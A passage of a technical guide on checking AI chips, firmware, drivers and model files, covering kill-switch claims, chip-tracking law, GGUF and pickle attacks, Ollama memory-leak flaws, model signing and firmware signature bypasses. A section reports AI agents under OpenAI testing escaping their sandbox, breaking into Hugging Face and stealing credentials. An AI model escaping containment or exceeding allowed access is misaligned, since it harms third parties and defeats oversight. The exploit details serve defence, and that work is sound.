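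The regulator's two grounds were that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and that unnamed American AI experts had supposedly revealed that the technology for locating and disabling Nvidia's chips was "mature". In the statement, as translated in heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, the regulator doesn't identify a component, a firmware version or a test. Even if the technology for a kill switch is mature, Nvidia may not have put one in the H20.

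Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. Its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that hackers who discovered a hidden switch could use it too. The post cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers soon found basic flaws. This argument explains why a sensible company wouldn't build a kill switch, but it doesn't show that the H20 has none. The post recommends independent validation of products in general, but mentions no independent audit of the H20 and includes no firmware source code.

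The Chinese side didn't publish technical evidence either. The state media account Yuyuan Tantian claimed a hardware backdoor could allow "remote shutdown", and the newspaper People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia, according to Reuters in The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. By 12 August, the authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

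Both sides had commercial and political reasons for their claims, so their statements deserve little weight. A single recording of an H20 shutting down on a remote command would be strong evidence for the accusation, but none appeared. Nvidia would have had the much harder task of proving that no such function existed. It could have come closer by letting outside experts examine the firmware source and check that it compiled to the same files as those on the cards.

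An owner can do a limited test by watching the host computer's network traffic. A workstation GPU normally has no network connection of its own, so a remote command has to pass through the host, where the owner can also block traffic. If nothing suspicious appears for a year, remote tracking during that year becomes less likely. But a card could also stop working on a date stored in its firmware, and watching the network would not reveal that in advance.

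The accusation is therefore unproven, and outsiders can't check the denial. This is normal for closed firmware, whichever country the chip comes from.

### The proposed location checks

The US proposal the Chinese regulator mentioned was the Chip Security Act, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced in May 2025. It aims to stop advanced chips from reaching China after a legal sale to another country.

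A House committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes this version as mandating location verification, while ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* says that it does not force companies to include tracking technology or remote shutdown. The reports differ because the bill, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably reveal illegal diversion, but allows the mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as regular inspections. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

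By early December 2026, the bill was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence act. Congress still had to pass that act, which it has done every year for half a century.

The option that matters most to owners is the "ping", in which the chip itself answers a location check. A chip could simply report its position, but a smuggler could forge that. A stronger version measures delay. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the answer takes 4 milliseconds to come back, the chip is at most

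(4 ÷ 2) × 200 = 400 km

from the server. A chip in Beijing couldn't pass as one in Kuala Lumpur, over 4,000 km away, because the round trip would take more than 40 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer.

Supporters point to smuggling. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, following a similar case the previous November. Supporters also believe the checks are practical. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, concluded in September that pings were the cheapest option. They are also the hardest to evade.

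The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't confirm this, but its later actions make the claim of infeasibility look weak. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some foreign AI cloud companies to run Fleet Intelligence, its own tool for verifying which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

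Another objection is cost, which Reuters raises in *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, published in The Standard. Rehman, who has no legal training, supports the bill's aim but objects that it is too weak. Smugglers can plan around inspections held at regular intervals.

For someone verifying updates, the better objection to a location check is that it adds closed code that is expected to make outside connections. In arguing against kill switches, Nvidia distinguished hidden hardware controls from optional software that customers knowingly run. Fleet Intelligence is still visible to the customers who run it, but for some of them it is no longer optional. A location check would be easier to accept if the vendor published its source code, kept it separate from the rest of the firmware, and let owners see every message it sends.

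The current bill wouldn't allow anyone to switch off a diverted chip, but Foster's next proposal might. Infobae reports that he plans a bill next year that would require advanced processors to have a licence and verify it before going online. An office could then lose the use of its AI server if the licensing service failed or a government withdrew the licence. Neither plan would necessarily cover every card that local users buy, since the current bill concerns advanced chips that leave the United States.

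### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia's role may soon extend beyond the chip and its software. On 3 September 2026, it confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the largest public site for model files, for $12.93 billion. The site has more than three million models and 18 million users, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). The founding team of llama.cpp joined Hugging Face earlier that year, so the purchase would also bring the developers of the most widely used open runtime code under Nvidia.

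Nvidia expects its purchase of Hugging Face to close in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, an October Reuters report carried by NDTV.

Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open to every model builder and not to require Nvidia chips. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) recalls that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI and turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. Nvidia's promises may well be sincere, but they mostly address competition. They don't cover what happens if someone breaks into the company that owns several layers of the same machine,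 or if a government gives that company orders. Nvidia warned investors that government restrictions could affect the Hugging Face platform, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*.

Comparing sources is less useful when the same company owns both. Nvidia publishes over 500 models on Hugging Face, and a user might compare a file's hash there with the one on Nvidia's own site. Suppose each company has a 1% chance each year of publishing a false hash for that file. If the two are independent, the chance that both do so is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. If one company controls both pages, a single order or break-in could change both hashes, so the chance that both are false could be as high as 1%.

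There is no sign that Nvidia intends anything of the kind, and a large company may well protect the site better than a small one could. But users can keep some independence with little effort by recording the hashes of the models and runtimes they rely on now and storing copies somewhere that neither company controls. Anyone can also maintain a separate version of llama.cpp because its code is open source, but nobody outside Nvidia can do that for its GPU firmware.

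## Checking model files before the runtime opens them

Recording a model's hash lets an owner see later whether the file has changed, but it doesn't show whether the file was safe to open. A bad model file can lead to wrong answers, as with the tampered model that leaves out a penalty clause. It can also attack the runtime while the runtime is reading it, before anyone has typed a prompt. How easily it can do that depends mainly on the file format.

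### Formats that run code and formats that hold data

Pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding them. Some of these instructions import a function by name and call it, including functions that can start another program. PyTorch, the library most developers use to train models, saves its files this way, usually with the ending `.bin`, `.pt` or `.pth`. Opening one with an unrestricted loader runs any code its author put in it. Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default allows only functions on a short approved list. Earlier versions also had this restricted mode, but a flaw in it (CVE-2025-32434) still let a file run code.

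Safetensors was designed to avoid this problem, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. The file starts with the length of its header. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor (a block of the model's weights), and the rest of the file contains only the numbers.

A safe format doesn't help if the download also contains a program. According to the security blog Hive Security, someone copied the description of OpenAI's privacy-filter model word for word into a fake Hugging Face page. The page reached first place on the site's trending list, with over 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. A file called `loader.py` fetched commands from a remote server and installed password-stealing software on Windows machines that ran it. Nobody knows how many of those downloads led to an infection. Runtimes such as vLLM run Python code from a model's page only if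 the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option, which is best left off.

### What a GGUF file contains

llama.cpp and Ollama use GGUF, which puts nearly everything the runtime needs into one file. Suiche (2026), in *Bleeding Llama*, a post written by his AI agent, describes the layout.

| Part | Contents | Possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Identifying bytes, format version, number of entries | A false count can make a careless reader reserve too little memory |
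| Metadata | Model type, context length, vocabulary, chat template | A template can carry hidden instructions |
| Tensor list | Name, shape, number type and position of each tensor | A false shape can send the reader past the end of the data |
| Tensor data | The weights | Harmful training |

GGUF files are meant to hold data, but a parser (the code that reads the file's structure) still has to process every field. In 2024, Cisco Talos reported several flaws in llama.cpp's GGUF parser that an attacker could have exploited with a malformed file to run code.

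The chat template is the part of the metadata most like a program. A model receives one continuous text, so the runtime must mark where the instructions, the user's message and earlier answers begin and end. The template defines these marks, and the runtime applies it to every request. Templates are usually written in Jinja, a small language with conditions and loops. llama-cpp-python, a Python wrapper for llama.cpp, once ran templates without restricting them (CVE-2024-34359), so a template in a GGUF file could run commands on the machine.

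Even a properly restricted template can do harm. Whenever a message contains the word "contract", for example, it could add an instruction to ignore penalties. The weights would be unchanged, and tests without that word in the prompt would show nothing unusual. But a template is readable text, so the owner can compare it with the one the model's developer published. `gguf-dump --json` prints the template stored in the file, and `ollama show --template` prints the one Ollama will use, which may be different.

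### How a file made Ollama leak its memory

Until version 0.17.1, Ollama used the tensor list without checking it against the file. Researchers at the security company Cyera found this vulnerability, CVE-2026-7482, and named it Bleeding Llama. An attack had four stages.

1. The attacker sends Ollama a GGUF file and asks it to create a model from it. This is a normal feature, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* notes that Ollama's own distribution requires no login for it.
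2. Ollama works out the size of a tensor from its declared shape. In Suiche's sample file, the shape gives 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each, or 8,192 bytes, but the file contains only 256 bytes of data.
3. Ollama converts all 8,192 bytes to another number type. After the first 256, it is reading whatever else the program has in memory, which comes to 7,936 bytes.
4. Ollama saves the result as a new model, and the attacker tells it to upload that model to a server they control.

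The missing check would have compared 8,192 with 256 and stopped the read. According to Suiche, the C++ loader that llama.cpp uses tracks how many bytes remain in the file and refuses any larger read, but Ollama's developers rewrote this part in Go without an equivalent check. The post attributes the leak to old data left in a newly reserved buffer, which can't be right as written because Go fills new buffers with zeros. Red Hat's explanation, a read past the end of an existing buffer, is more convincing.

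The attacker also had to choose a conversion that would keep the stolen text intact. Runtimes usually convert models to save space by rounding the weights to fewer bits (quantization), which would have scrambled the text. The attacker avoided this by labelling the tensor as 16-bit numbers and asking for 32-bit ones. Suppose the leaked memory contains the letters *Hi*. These two bytes make 2,704 when read as one 16-bit number. The 32-bit format can represent that number exactly, so the attacker can convert it back and get *Hi*. If Ollama had rounded to multiples of 400 to fit the number into 4 bits, it would have stored 2,800, which converts back to *xi*.

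Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the source of Hartmann's figure, estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. Some of them had probably been updated, because *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) dates the fixed version to 25 February, ten weeks before Cyera's advisory. But the estimate leaves out servers reachable only from an office network, where a colleague or an infected laptop could have carried out the same attack.

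An attacker could read other users' prompts, system prompts (the standing instructions for a model) and environment variables, which often contain access keys. On the law firm's server, that could include a contract another user was summarising. Red Hat rates the flaw's severity 9.1 out of 10, although a default installation accepts requests only from its own machine.

### Whether CVE-2026-5757 is the same flaw

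CERT Coordination Center's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) describes a nearly identical flaw, CVE-2026-5757. Ollama uses a size from the file's header without comparing it with the data, reads too far during quantization, and can upload the result. Go normally prevents reads outside a buffer, but according to the notice, the code used `unsafe.Slice`, a function that bypasses this protection.

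Different people found the two flaws. Jeremy Brown found CVE-2026-5757 with the help of AI, and the centre notified Ollama on 9 February, 16 days before 0.17.1 was released. The centre couldn't reach the developers, and on 22 April it wrote that no patch was available.

The fix in 0.17.1 may have covered both CVE-2026-5757 and CVE-2026-7482 without the CERT Coordination Center knowing, or Ollama may have had two unchecked reads in the same code and fixed only one. A single flaw seems more likely, because the cause, the operation and the upload route all match. But the centre also warns that an attacker could write to memory, whereas Red Hat scored CVE-2026-7482 on the assumption that an attacker can't change anything. Without confirmation from Ollama, it is safer to treat CVE-2026-5757 as possibly still open after 0.17.1. The centre advises owners to restrict or disable model uploads and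 accept only models from sources they can verify.

### How well model scanners work

A model scanner looks for dangerous content without loading the model. For a pickle file, it typically checks the functions the file would call against a list of known dangerous ones. An attacker can get past it by using a function that isn't on the list, or by packing the file in a way the loader can read but the scanner can't.

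*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) searched systematically for gaps in pickle scanners. It found 22 ways that five AI frameworks load pickle data, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. It also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse. Attacks built on these functions evaded nearly every scanner, and 89% evaded even the best one. The researchers designed these attacks to avoid detection, so scanners will do better against careless attackers who reuse old methods.

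Approving known functions works better than searching for malicious ones. PickleBall, a tool by Kellas, Christou and colleagues (2025), analyses a library's source code to work out which functions its models need, and blocks all others when a file loads. It blocked every malicious model in the team's collection but loaded only 79.8% of the harmless ones. The team also found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. For someone choosing a model to run locally, refusing pickle files is simpler than relying on either kind of tool, because most well-known models are also available as safetensors or GGUF.

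GGUF files need a different kind of scanner, because the danger comes from inconsistent numbers in the file. The detector that accompanies Suiche's post has six rules, including one that flags tensors whose declared size exceeds the data in the file and others that flag tensors that overlap or have a dimension of zero. Its author also made the four malicious sample files supplied for testing it, so detecting them is weak evidence that it would catch a real attacker's files. Checking that the declared sizes fit the file takes only simple arithmetic, though, and would have stopped CVE-2026-7482.

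### Signing a whole model

A signature shows who approved a model's files, which a scan for signs of harm does not. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, is an open format for such signatures. An OMS signature covers a model's files together, which prevents mix-and-match attacks such as combining this year's weights with last year's tokenizer (the file that defines how text becomes numbers).

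Suppose a developer publishes a model called Sandpiper as two safetensors files, a tokenizer and a configuration file. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, gives the fullest account of the signing process in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

1. The signing program computes a SHA-256 hash for each of the four files. For extremely large files, it can hash portions separately and in parallel.
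2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, and puts the manifest into a standard form so that the same files always give the same bytes.
3. It writes the manifest as an in-toto statement, the format that provenance statements use, and signs it. The developer can use a stored key, a company certificate or one of Sigstore's short-lived certificates.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the certificate in a separate file called a bundle. With Sigstore, the bundle also contains the proof that the log has an entry. The model files don't change.

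The user then checks the model with a command like this one, adapted from *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025).

```
model_signing verify sandpiper/ \
  --signature sandpiper.sig \
  --identity releases@sandpiper.example \
  --identity_provider "$PROVIDER"
```

`PROVIDER` is the login service that confirmed the developer's identity. The program verifies the signature, checks that the certificate names the expected identity, hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. The user should also reject any file that isn't in the manifest, such as an unexpected `loader.py`.

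Many local users download a GGUF file that a volunteer converted from the developer's safetensors files. The developer's signature doesn't cover the converted file, because its bytes are different. The volunteer can sign it, but then the user has to trust the volunteer as well as the developer. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes linking these signatures so that users can trace a converted model back to its source. Until that is common, a careful user can verify the original files and convert them with llama.cpp's script.

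### How long the hashing takes

People sometimes object that large models take too long to hash. A recent processor with built-in SHA-256 instructions can hash roughly 2 GB per second on one core, so a 100 GB model takes

100 ÷ 2 = 50 seconds

if the drive can keep up. An older solid-state drive that reads 0.5 GB per second makes it 200 seconds, and a hard disk at 0.15 GB per second makes it about 11 minutes.

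Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, write that hashing 100 GB on an ordinary processor can take several minutes. But they also estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which implies a faster rate of 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. At that rate, hashing 100 GB takes 36 to 72 seconds, which agrees with the calculation above. Several minutes is realistic for a slow drive or an old processor.

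The two researchers, who work at Intel, propose hashing on the GPU instead, in less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That time can't include moving the data to the GPU. At the 32 GB per second they give for the connection to the card, moving 100 GB takes about 3 seconds, and reading it from a drive at 5 GB per second takes 20 seconds. The method could help a company that checks thousands of models a day, but on one workstation it would save perhaps half a minute.

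If a program checks a model file on disk and the runtime opens it an hour later, an attacker with access to the machine can replace the file in between. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends checking the file both after the download and just before loading. An owner can reduce this risk further by keeping checked models in a folder that the runtime's account can read but not change.

### Which sites sign models

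NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs them just before publication, so the signature doesn't reveal changes made after training but before signing. One of NVIDIA's examples is a 131 GB version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Its signature identifies NVIDIA as the publisher but doesn't show whether the files match what Meta released.

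NVIDIA's instructions tell the user to download the public certificate from the NGC site, which also supplies the model and the signature, so an intruder there could replace all three. Users are better off saving the certificate, comparing it with a copy obtained over another network, and using the saved copy from then on.

Hugging Face and Ollama are harder to assess. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing program in April 2025, named Hugging Face only as a site that could build in signature checks. A developer can already upload a signature alongside a model, as IBM said in October 2025 it would for its Granite 4.0 models, but the user then has to verify it. Ollama's client compares each part of a download with a SHA-256 hash, but it gets the hashes from the server that supplies the model. As of late 2026, it is safest to assume that neither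 has checked a publisher's signature for the user unless its documentation says so.

### What a valid model signature leaves open

If someone adds poisoned examples to the training data, the developer may unknowingly sign a harmful model, and the signature will be valid. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing during training, so that users can at least tell whether the published model is the one that training produced.

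The signer can also be dishonest. The fake privacy-filter page could have carried a valid signature from its real author. A signed statement may also include claims about a model, such as a test score. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that users trust a signer less after catching it making a false claim, but this helps only after someone has discovered the false claim.

A signature does not protect the parser either. A GGUF file with a false tensor size would have caused the same leak in Ollama whether or not its author had signed it. A rule that accepts only certain signers would have kept out a stranger's file, provided the server applied the rule before opening the file.

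OMS manifests have no expiry date, unlike TUF metadata, so a site can keep offering an old signed model after the developer has withdrawn it. Model signing eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model only if users check every download against a signer identity they learned from another source, and reject a model whose signature has disappeared. The Coalition for Secure AI's claim that signing "completely" eliminates this risk depends on users doing both.

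### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines for processing datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. One way in was an unrestricted Jinja expression in a dataset's configuration, the same kind of mistake as in llama-cpp-python.

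Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI has reported any altered model files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small apps hosted on the site). Hugging Face published a longer timeline on 27 July, which also lists models as unaffected, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. In OpenAI's account, the agents wrote to public datasets to pass commands and store stolen data. They also changed a private source repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, but nobody merged it.

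These statements are good evidence, though stronger for software than for models. Hugging Face compared its published container images and packages with their expected hashes, and they matched. For models, it reported only that it had found no sign of tampering. Outsiders could confirm this for a particular model if its publisher had signed it or a user had recorded its hash before July.

The agents also obtained 14 users' credentials from a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Someone with such a credential can replace a user's model through the normal upload process, without breaking into Hugging Face. The table shows which replaced models a user would detect if they check for the right signer. The last column covers Sigstore's proposal that sites could sign unsigned models when they arrive.

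| What the intruder controls | No signature | Signed by the publisher | Signed by the site on upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's upload credential | Undetected | Detected | Undetected, because the site signs the replacement |
| The site's storage | Undetected | Detected | Detected |
| The site's storage and signing key | Undetected | Detected | Undetected |
| Publisher's signing key and upload credential | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected |

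A previously recorded hash would detect the replacement in every row, but only for a version the user already knows. For a new version, a publisher's signature gives the best protection, provided the publisher keeps the signing key away from the hosting site.

Inside OpenAI's own network, the same agents made a cache store their container image under the name of a trusted one, so a machine that requested the trusted image by name could have received theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. A machine that requested the trusted image by its hash would have rejected the substitute, and the same check would reject a substituted model file.

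### Accepting one model

For a new model on the office server, the owner can combine these checks in the following order.

1. Choose safetensors or GGUF, and reject models that need their own Python code. vLLM may fall back to pickle files if it finds no others, which `--load-format safetensors` prevents.
2. Download a particular commit from the model's page, not just the latest version, into a folder the runtime can't read. Record the SHA-256 hash of each file.
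3. Verify the publisher's signature if there is one. If there isn't, compare the hashes with those on a site that a different company runs.
4. For a GGUF file, check that every tensor fits inside the file, and compare the chat template with the developer's. Ask for an explanation of any difference, since people who convert models sometimes correct genuine mistakes in templates.
5. Do any conversion on a separate machine that holds no client data or access keys, so that a flaw like CVE-2026-7482 has nothing valuable to leak.
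6. Move the files to the runtime's read-only folder and hash them again before loading.

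## Checking driver and firmware packages before installation

A bad driver or bad firmware is much harder to remove than a bad model file, which an owner can delete and replace with another download. Few owners can read driver or firmware code, so the checks before installation rely mostly on signatures.

### How Windows and Linux decide which drivers to load

A Windows driver package contains a catalogue, a file that lists the hashes of the package's other files. The chip maker normally submits the driver to Microsoft's Windows Hardware Compatibility Program (WHCP), and Microsoft signs the catalogue. Before loading the driver, the Windows kernel checks that an accepted signature covers it.

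Driver makers could once also use cross-signing, which let them sign drivers with their own certificates without sending them to Microsoft. Microsoft retired this program in 2021, but Neowin's *Microsoft is changing a Windows kernel policy that's been around for decades* notes that the kernel kept accepting the certificates after they expired. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, Windows stopped trusting these drivers by default with the April 2026 security update. Waxman (2026), in *Advancing Windows driver security*, announced an allow list that keeps some reputable old drivers working.

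The new policy covers Windows 11 from version 24H2 and Windows Server 2025, according to the announcement quoted in OSnews' *Microsoft removes trust for drivers signed with the cross-signed driver program*. Each machine starts in an evaluation mode, as VPNCentral's *Windows 11 and Server 2025 to block legacy cross-signed kernel drivers* explains, so an updated machine may not yet block cross-signed drivers.

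On Linux, the package manager verifies the distribution's signature before installing a driver, and the kernel can check a separate signature when it loads the driver. With Secure Boot on, Ubuntu's kernel accepts only drivers signed with Canonical's key or with a key that the owner has added.

Ubuntu offers Nvidia's driver either prebuilt and signed by Canonical, or as code that the machine compiles and signs itself. The second option keeps the private signing key on the machine's disk, where an intruder with administrator rights can use it to sign a malicious driver. The prebuilt version is therefore safer.

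### From a key in the chip to the last driver

When a PC starts, each stage can check the next before running it. An Ubuntu PC that uses every available check performs them in this order:

1. The processor or chipset contains the hash of a public key, which nobody can change after manufacture. Code fixed in the chip reads the first part of the system firmware and the full public key that comes with it. It compares the key's hash with the stored one, then uses the key to check the firmware's signature.
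2. The first part of the firmware checks the rest.
3. The firmware holds a list of keys for the programs that start an operating system, usually including Microsoft's. It uses them to check a small program called shim, which Microsoft has signed. This stage is UEFI Secure Boot.
4. Shim contains Canonical's public key, and the system uses it to check the boot menu program and the kernel.
5. The kernel checks the drivers.
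6. The graphics driver passes the GPU firmware to the card, which checks it with its own fixed code and keys, as the H100 does.

Many board makers never set the key for step 1. On those boards, someone who can write to the firmware chip can replace the first part of the firmware and disable every later check. The command `fwupdmgr security` reports whether this protection is on.

The 2011 Microsoft keys used in step 3 began to expire in June 2026. Supermicro's *Security Center* warns that machines with only those keys will stop receiving security updates for the Windows boot program. On Linux, `mokutil --db` lists the machine's keys, which should include Microsoft's 2023 keys.

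The owner can repeat some of these checks before installing a package, but not all of them.

| Package | What the owner can check | What only the device checks |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | Source, signature, signer's name, version | Nothing, since the operating system makes the check |
| GPU firmware in the driver package | That it came with a genuine driver package | Nvidia's or AMD's signature on the firmware |
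| System firmware | Source, hash, version, and sometimes a distributor's signature | The maker's signature, against a key in the chip or current firmware |
| Server management firmware | Source, hash, version | The maker's signature |
| Processor microcode | Source, version | AMD's or Intel's signature |

For the last four rows, the owner usually has neither a documented format nor a tool for checking the maker's signature. A device that accepts a genuine file might also accept a forged one, and the owner would see the same success message. Researchers found two such failures, described below, by reverse-engineering the checking code.

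### An updater that ran unsigned downloads

According to *The RCE that AMD wouldn't fix*, by a researcher known as MrBruh, AMD's AutoUpdate program downloaded its list of updates over HTTPS, but the links in the list used unencrypted HTTP. The program then ran each download without checking a signature, so an attacker on the same network could have replaced the file. Ollama's flawed updater used HTTPS, which made this attack much harder.

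MrBruh reported the flaw on 6 February 2026. AMD closed the report the same day because its reward program's terms excluded attacks on the network connection. After his post attracted attention, AMD reopened the case and asked him to take the post down until it had a fix. TechSpot's *AMD changes rules, denies researcher $10,000 bounty* reports that AMD later changed the program's rules to require researchers to stay silent until a fix is ready.

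AMD (2026) published its bulletin on 9 June and rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10. The bulletin lists fixed versions of three tools: Ryzen Master 2.14.3, µProf 5.3 and AMD Management Console 14.0.0.

The flaw may not have been exploitable. AMD had moved its update list to a new address, and AutoUpdate crashed when the old address redirected it there. The crash may have accidentally protected users while also preventing them from receiving updates.

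The fix is also in dispute. AMD told MrBruh that Ryzen Master now uses HTTPS and verifies signatures. He confirmed that it uses HTTPS but found only a CRC-32 check instead of signature verification. CRC-32 is a checksum for detecting accidental damage, and anyone can give a malicious file the expected value by adjusting four of its bytes. If MrBruh is right, an attacker on the network can no longer replace the download, but an intruder on AMD's server still can.

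AMD describes the affected tools as optional, and a runtime doesn't need them. The same applies to AMD's Radeon RGB tool, which has another signature-checking flaw listed in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). The simplest protection is to install the driver without the extra tools.

### Stolen keys that still worked after they expired

In early 2022, the group LAPSUS$ stole files from Nvidia and leaked two of its code-signing certificates with their private keys. Researchers soon found malware signed with the certificates. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* gives their expiry dates as 2014 and 2018.

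Windows accepted the leaked Nvidia certificates because of an exception for old drivers. Normally, a signature from an expired certificate needs a timestamp from before the expiry date. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that this rule applied only to certificates issued after 29 July 2015.

An owner who looked at the signer's name would have seen Nvidia's, as on a genuine driver. A better clue would have been that the file was recent but had no timestamp and a certificate that expired years ago. Microsoft can revoke a certificate or driver, but Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* notes that it does so only after someone notices and reports the abuse. The 2026 policy should stop most unknown cross-signed drivers on machines that enforce it, but it doesn't help if someone steals a key that Microsoft still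 accepts.

### A signature built on the wrong kind of hash

Microcode is code inside a processor that controls how it carries out some instructions. The system firmware or operating system can load a correction, called a patch, each time the machine starts. AMD's processors accept a patch only if it passes a signature check, but Google researchers found a way to forge patches that passed.

*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes an explanation of the flaw. AMD used a function called CMAC to compute the hashes in the signature check. CMAC is meant for people who share a secret key, and anyone who has the key can construct a different message with the same output.

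A toy version shows how. Start with 0. For each number in the message, add it to the running value, multiply by 7, add 3 and keep the last two digits. The 7 and the 3 are the key. For the message 10, 20:

7 × 10 + 3 = 73

7 × (73 + 20) + 3 = 654, which gives 54

An attacker who knows the key and wants the message to start with 40 instead gets 7 × 40 + 3 = 283, which reduces to 83. The genuine calculation had reached 93 before its second multiplication, so the attacker chooses 10 as the second number. This gives 83 + 10 = 93, and the result is again 54. SHA-256 has no secret key, and nobody knows how to cancel out a change in this way.

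Every AMD processor that uses the check must contain the CMAC key, so extracting it from one chip exposes all chips with the same key. The researchers recognised the key from an old Zen 1 processor as an example from a US government standard. AMD had reused it until at least the Zen 4 generation. The researchers could use it to forge a public key with the same hash as AMD's and a patch with the same hash as a genuine one.

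AMD rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10 and says an attacker needs administrator rights to exploit it. The main danger is therefore to confidential computing, which is supposed to protect data even from administrators. AMD had received no reports of real attacks, according to MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025).

Google told AMD about the flaw in September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix in December. The two companies planned to disclose the flaw in February 2025, but the motherboard maker ASUS mentioned it in release notes in January. The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. It also updates a separate security processor, so the new check is in place before the main processor can load a patch.

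This is why the owner needs new system firmware. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), operating-system updates alone can't fully fix the flaw, which affects the Zen 1 to Zen 5 generations. Without the firmware update, the processor can't verify AMD's newer patches. Recent Linux kernels then use the last compatible patches, from October 2025, but an older kernel may leave the processor running the much older microcode in its system firmware. The owner should update the system firmware first, then the kernel, then the microcode package.

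Linux 6.14 also added a check that compares AMD patches with a list of SHA-256 hashes in the kernel. This check doesn't rely on AMD's broken method, but an attacker who already controls the kernel can bypass it.

### An image that contained its own list of signed parts

Supermicro's server management controllers check the manufacturer's signature before installing new firmware. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), published by the firmware security company Binarly, describes the process. Each firmware image includes a table of the parts the signature covers. The controller hashes those parts together and checks the result against the signature.

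The uploaded image supplied this table, so an attacker could copy a genuine part to unused space, put malicious code in its original position and change the table to point to the copy. The controller would then hash the genuine copy, find a valid signature and install the whole image.

Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* credits Alexander Tereshkin of Nvidia's security research team with the first discovery. In January 2025, Supermicro published a fix that restricted where the listed parts could be, but Binarly bypassed it by adding a second table ahead of the genuine one. The next fix checked the table's position but dropped some earlier restrictions, and Binarly bypassed it too.

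Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, concludes that the third fix, released in January 2026, works on both boards he examined. On one, the controller now confirms that the signature covers the table it actually used. On the other, the new check allows so few positions that an attacker can't move any important part. But this check runs in the controller's ordinary operating system, so an intruder with full control of that system might still bypass it.

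Supermicro knows of no malicious use. It rates the latest flaws 7.2 in severity because an attacker needs administrator access to the controller. An owner who installed only the first fix could have been vulnerable for another year, so it is worth searching for later bulletins about a component even after patching it.

### Old drivers with valid signatures

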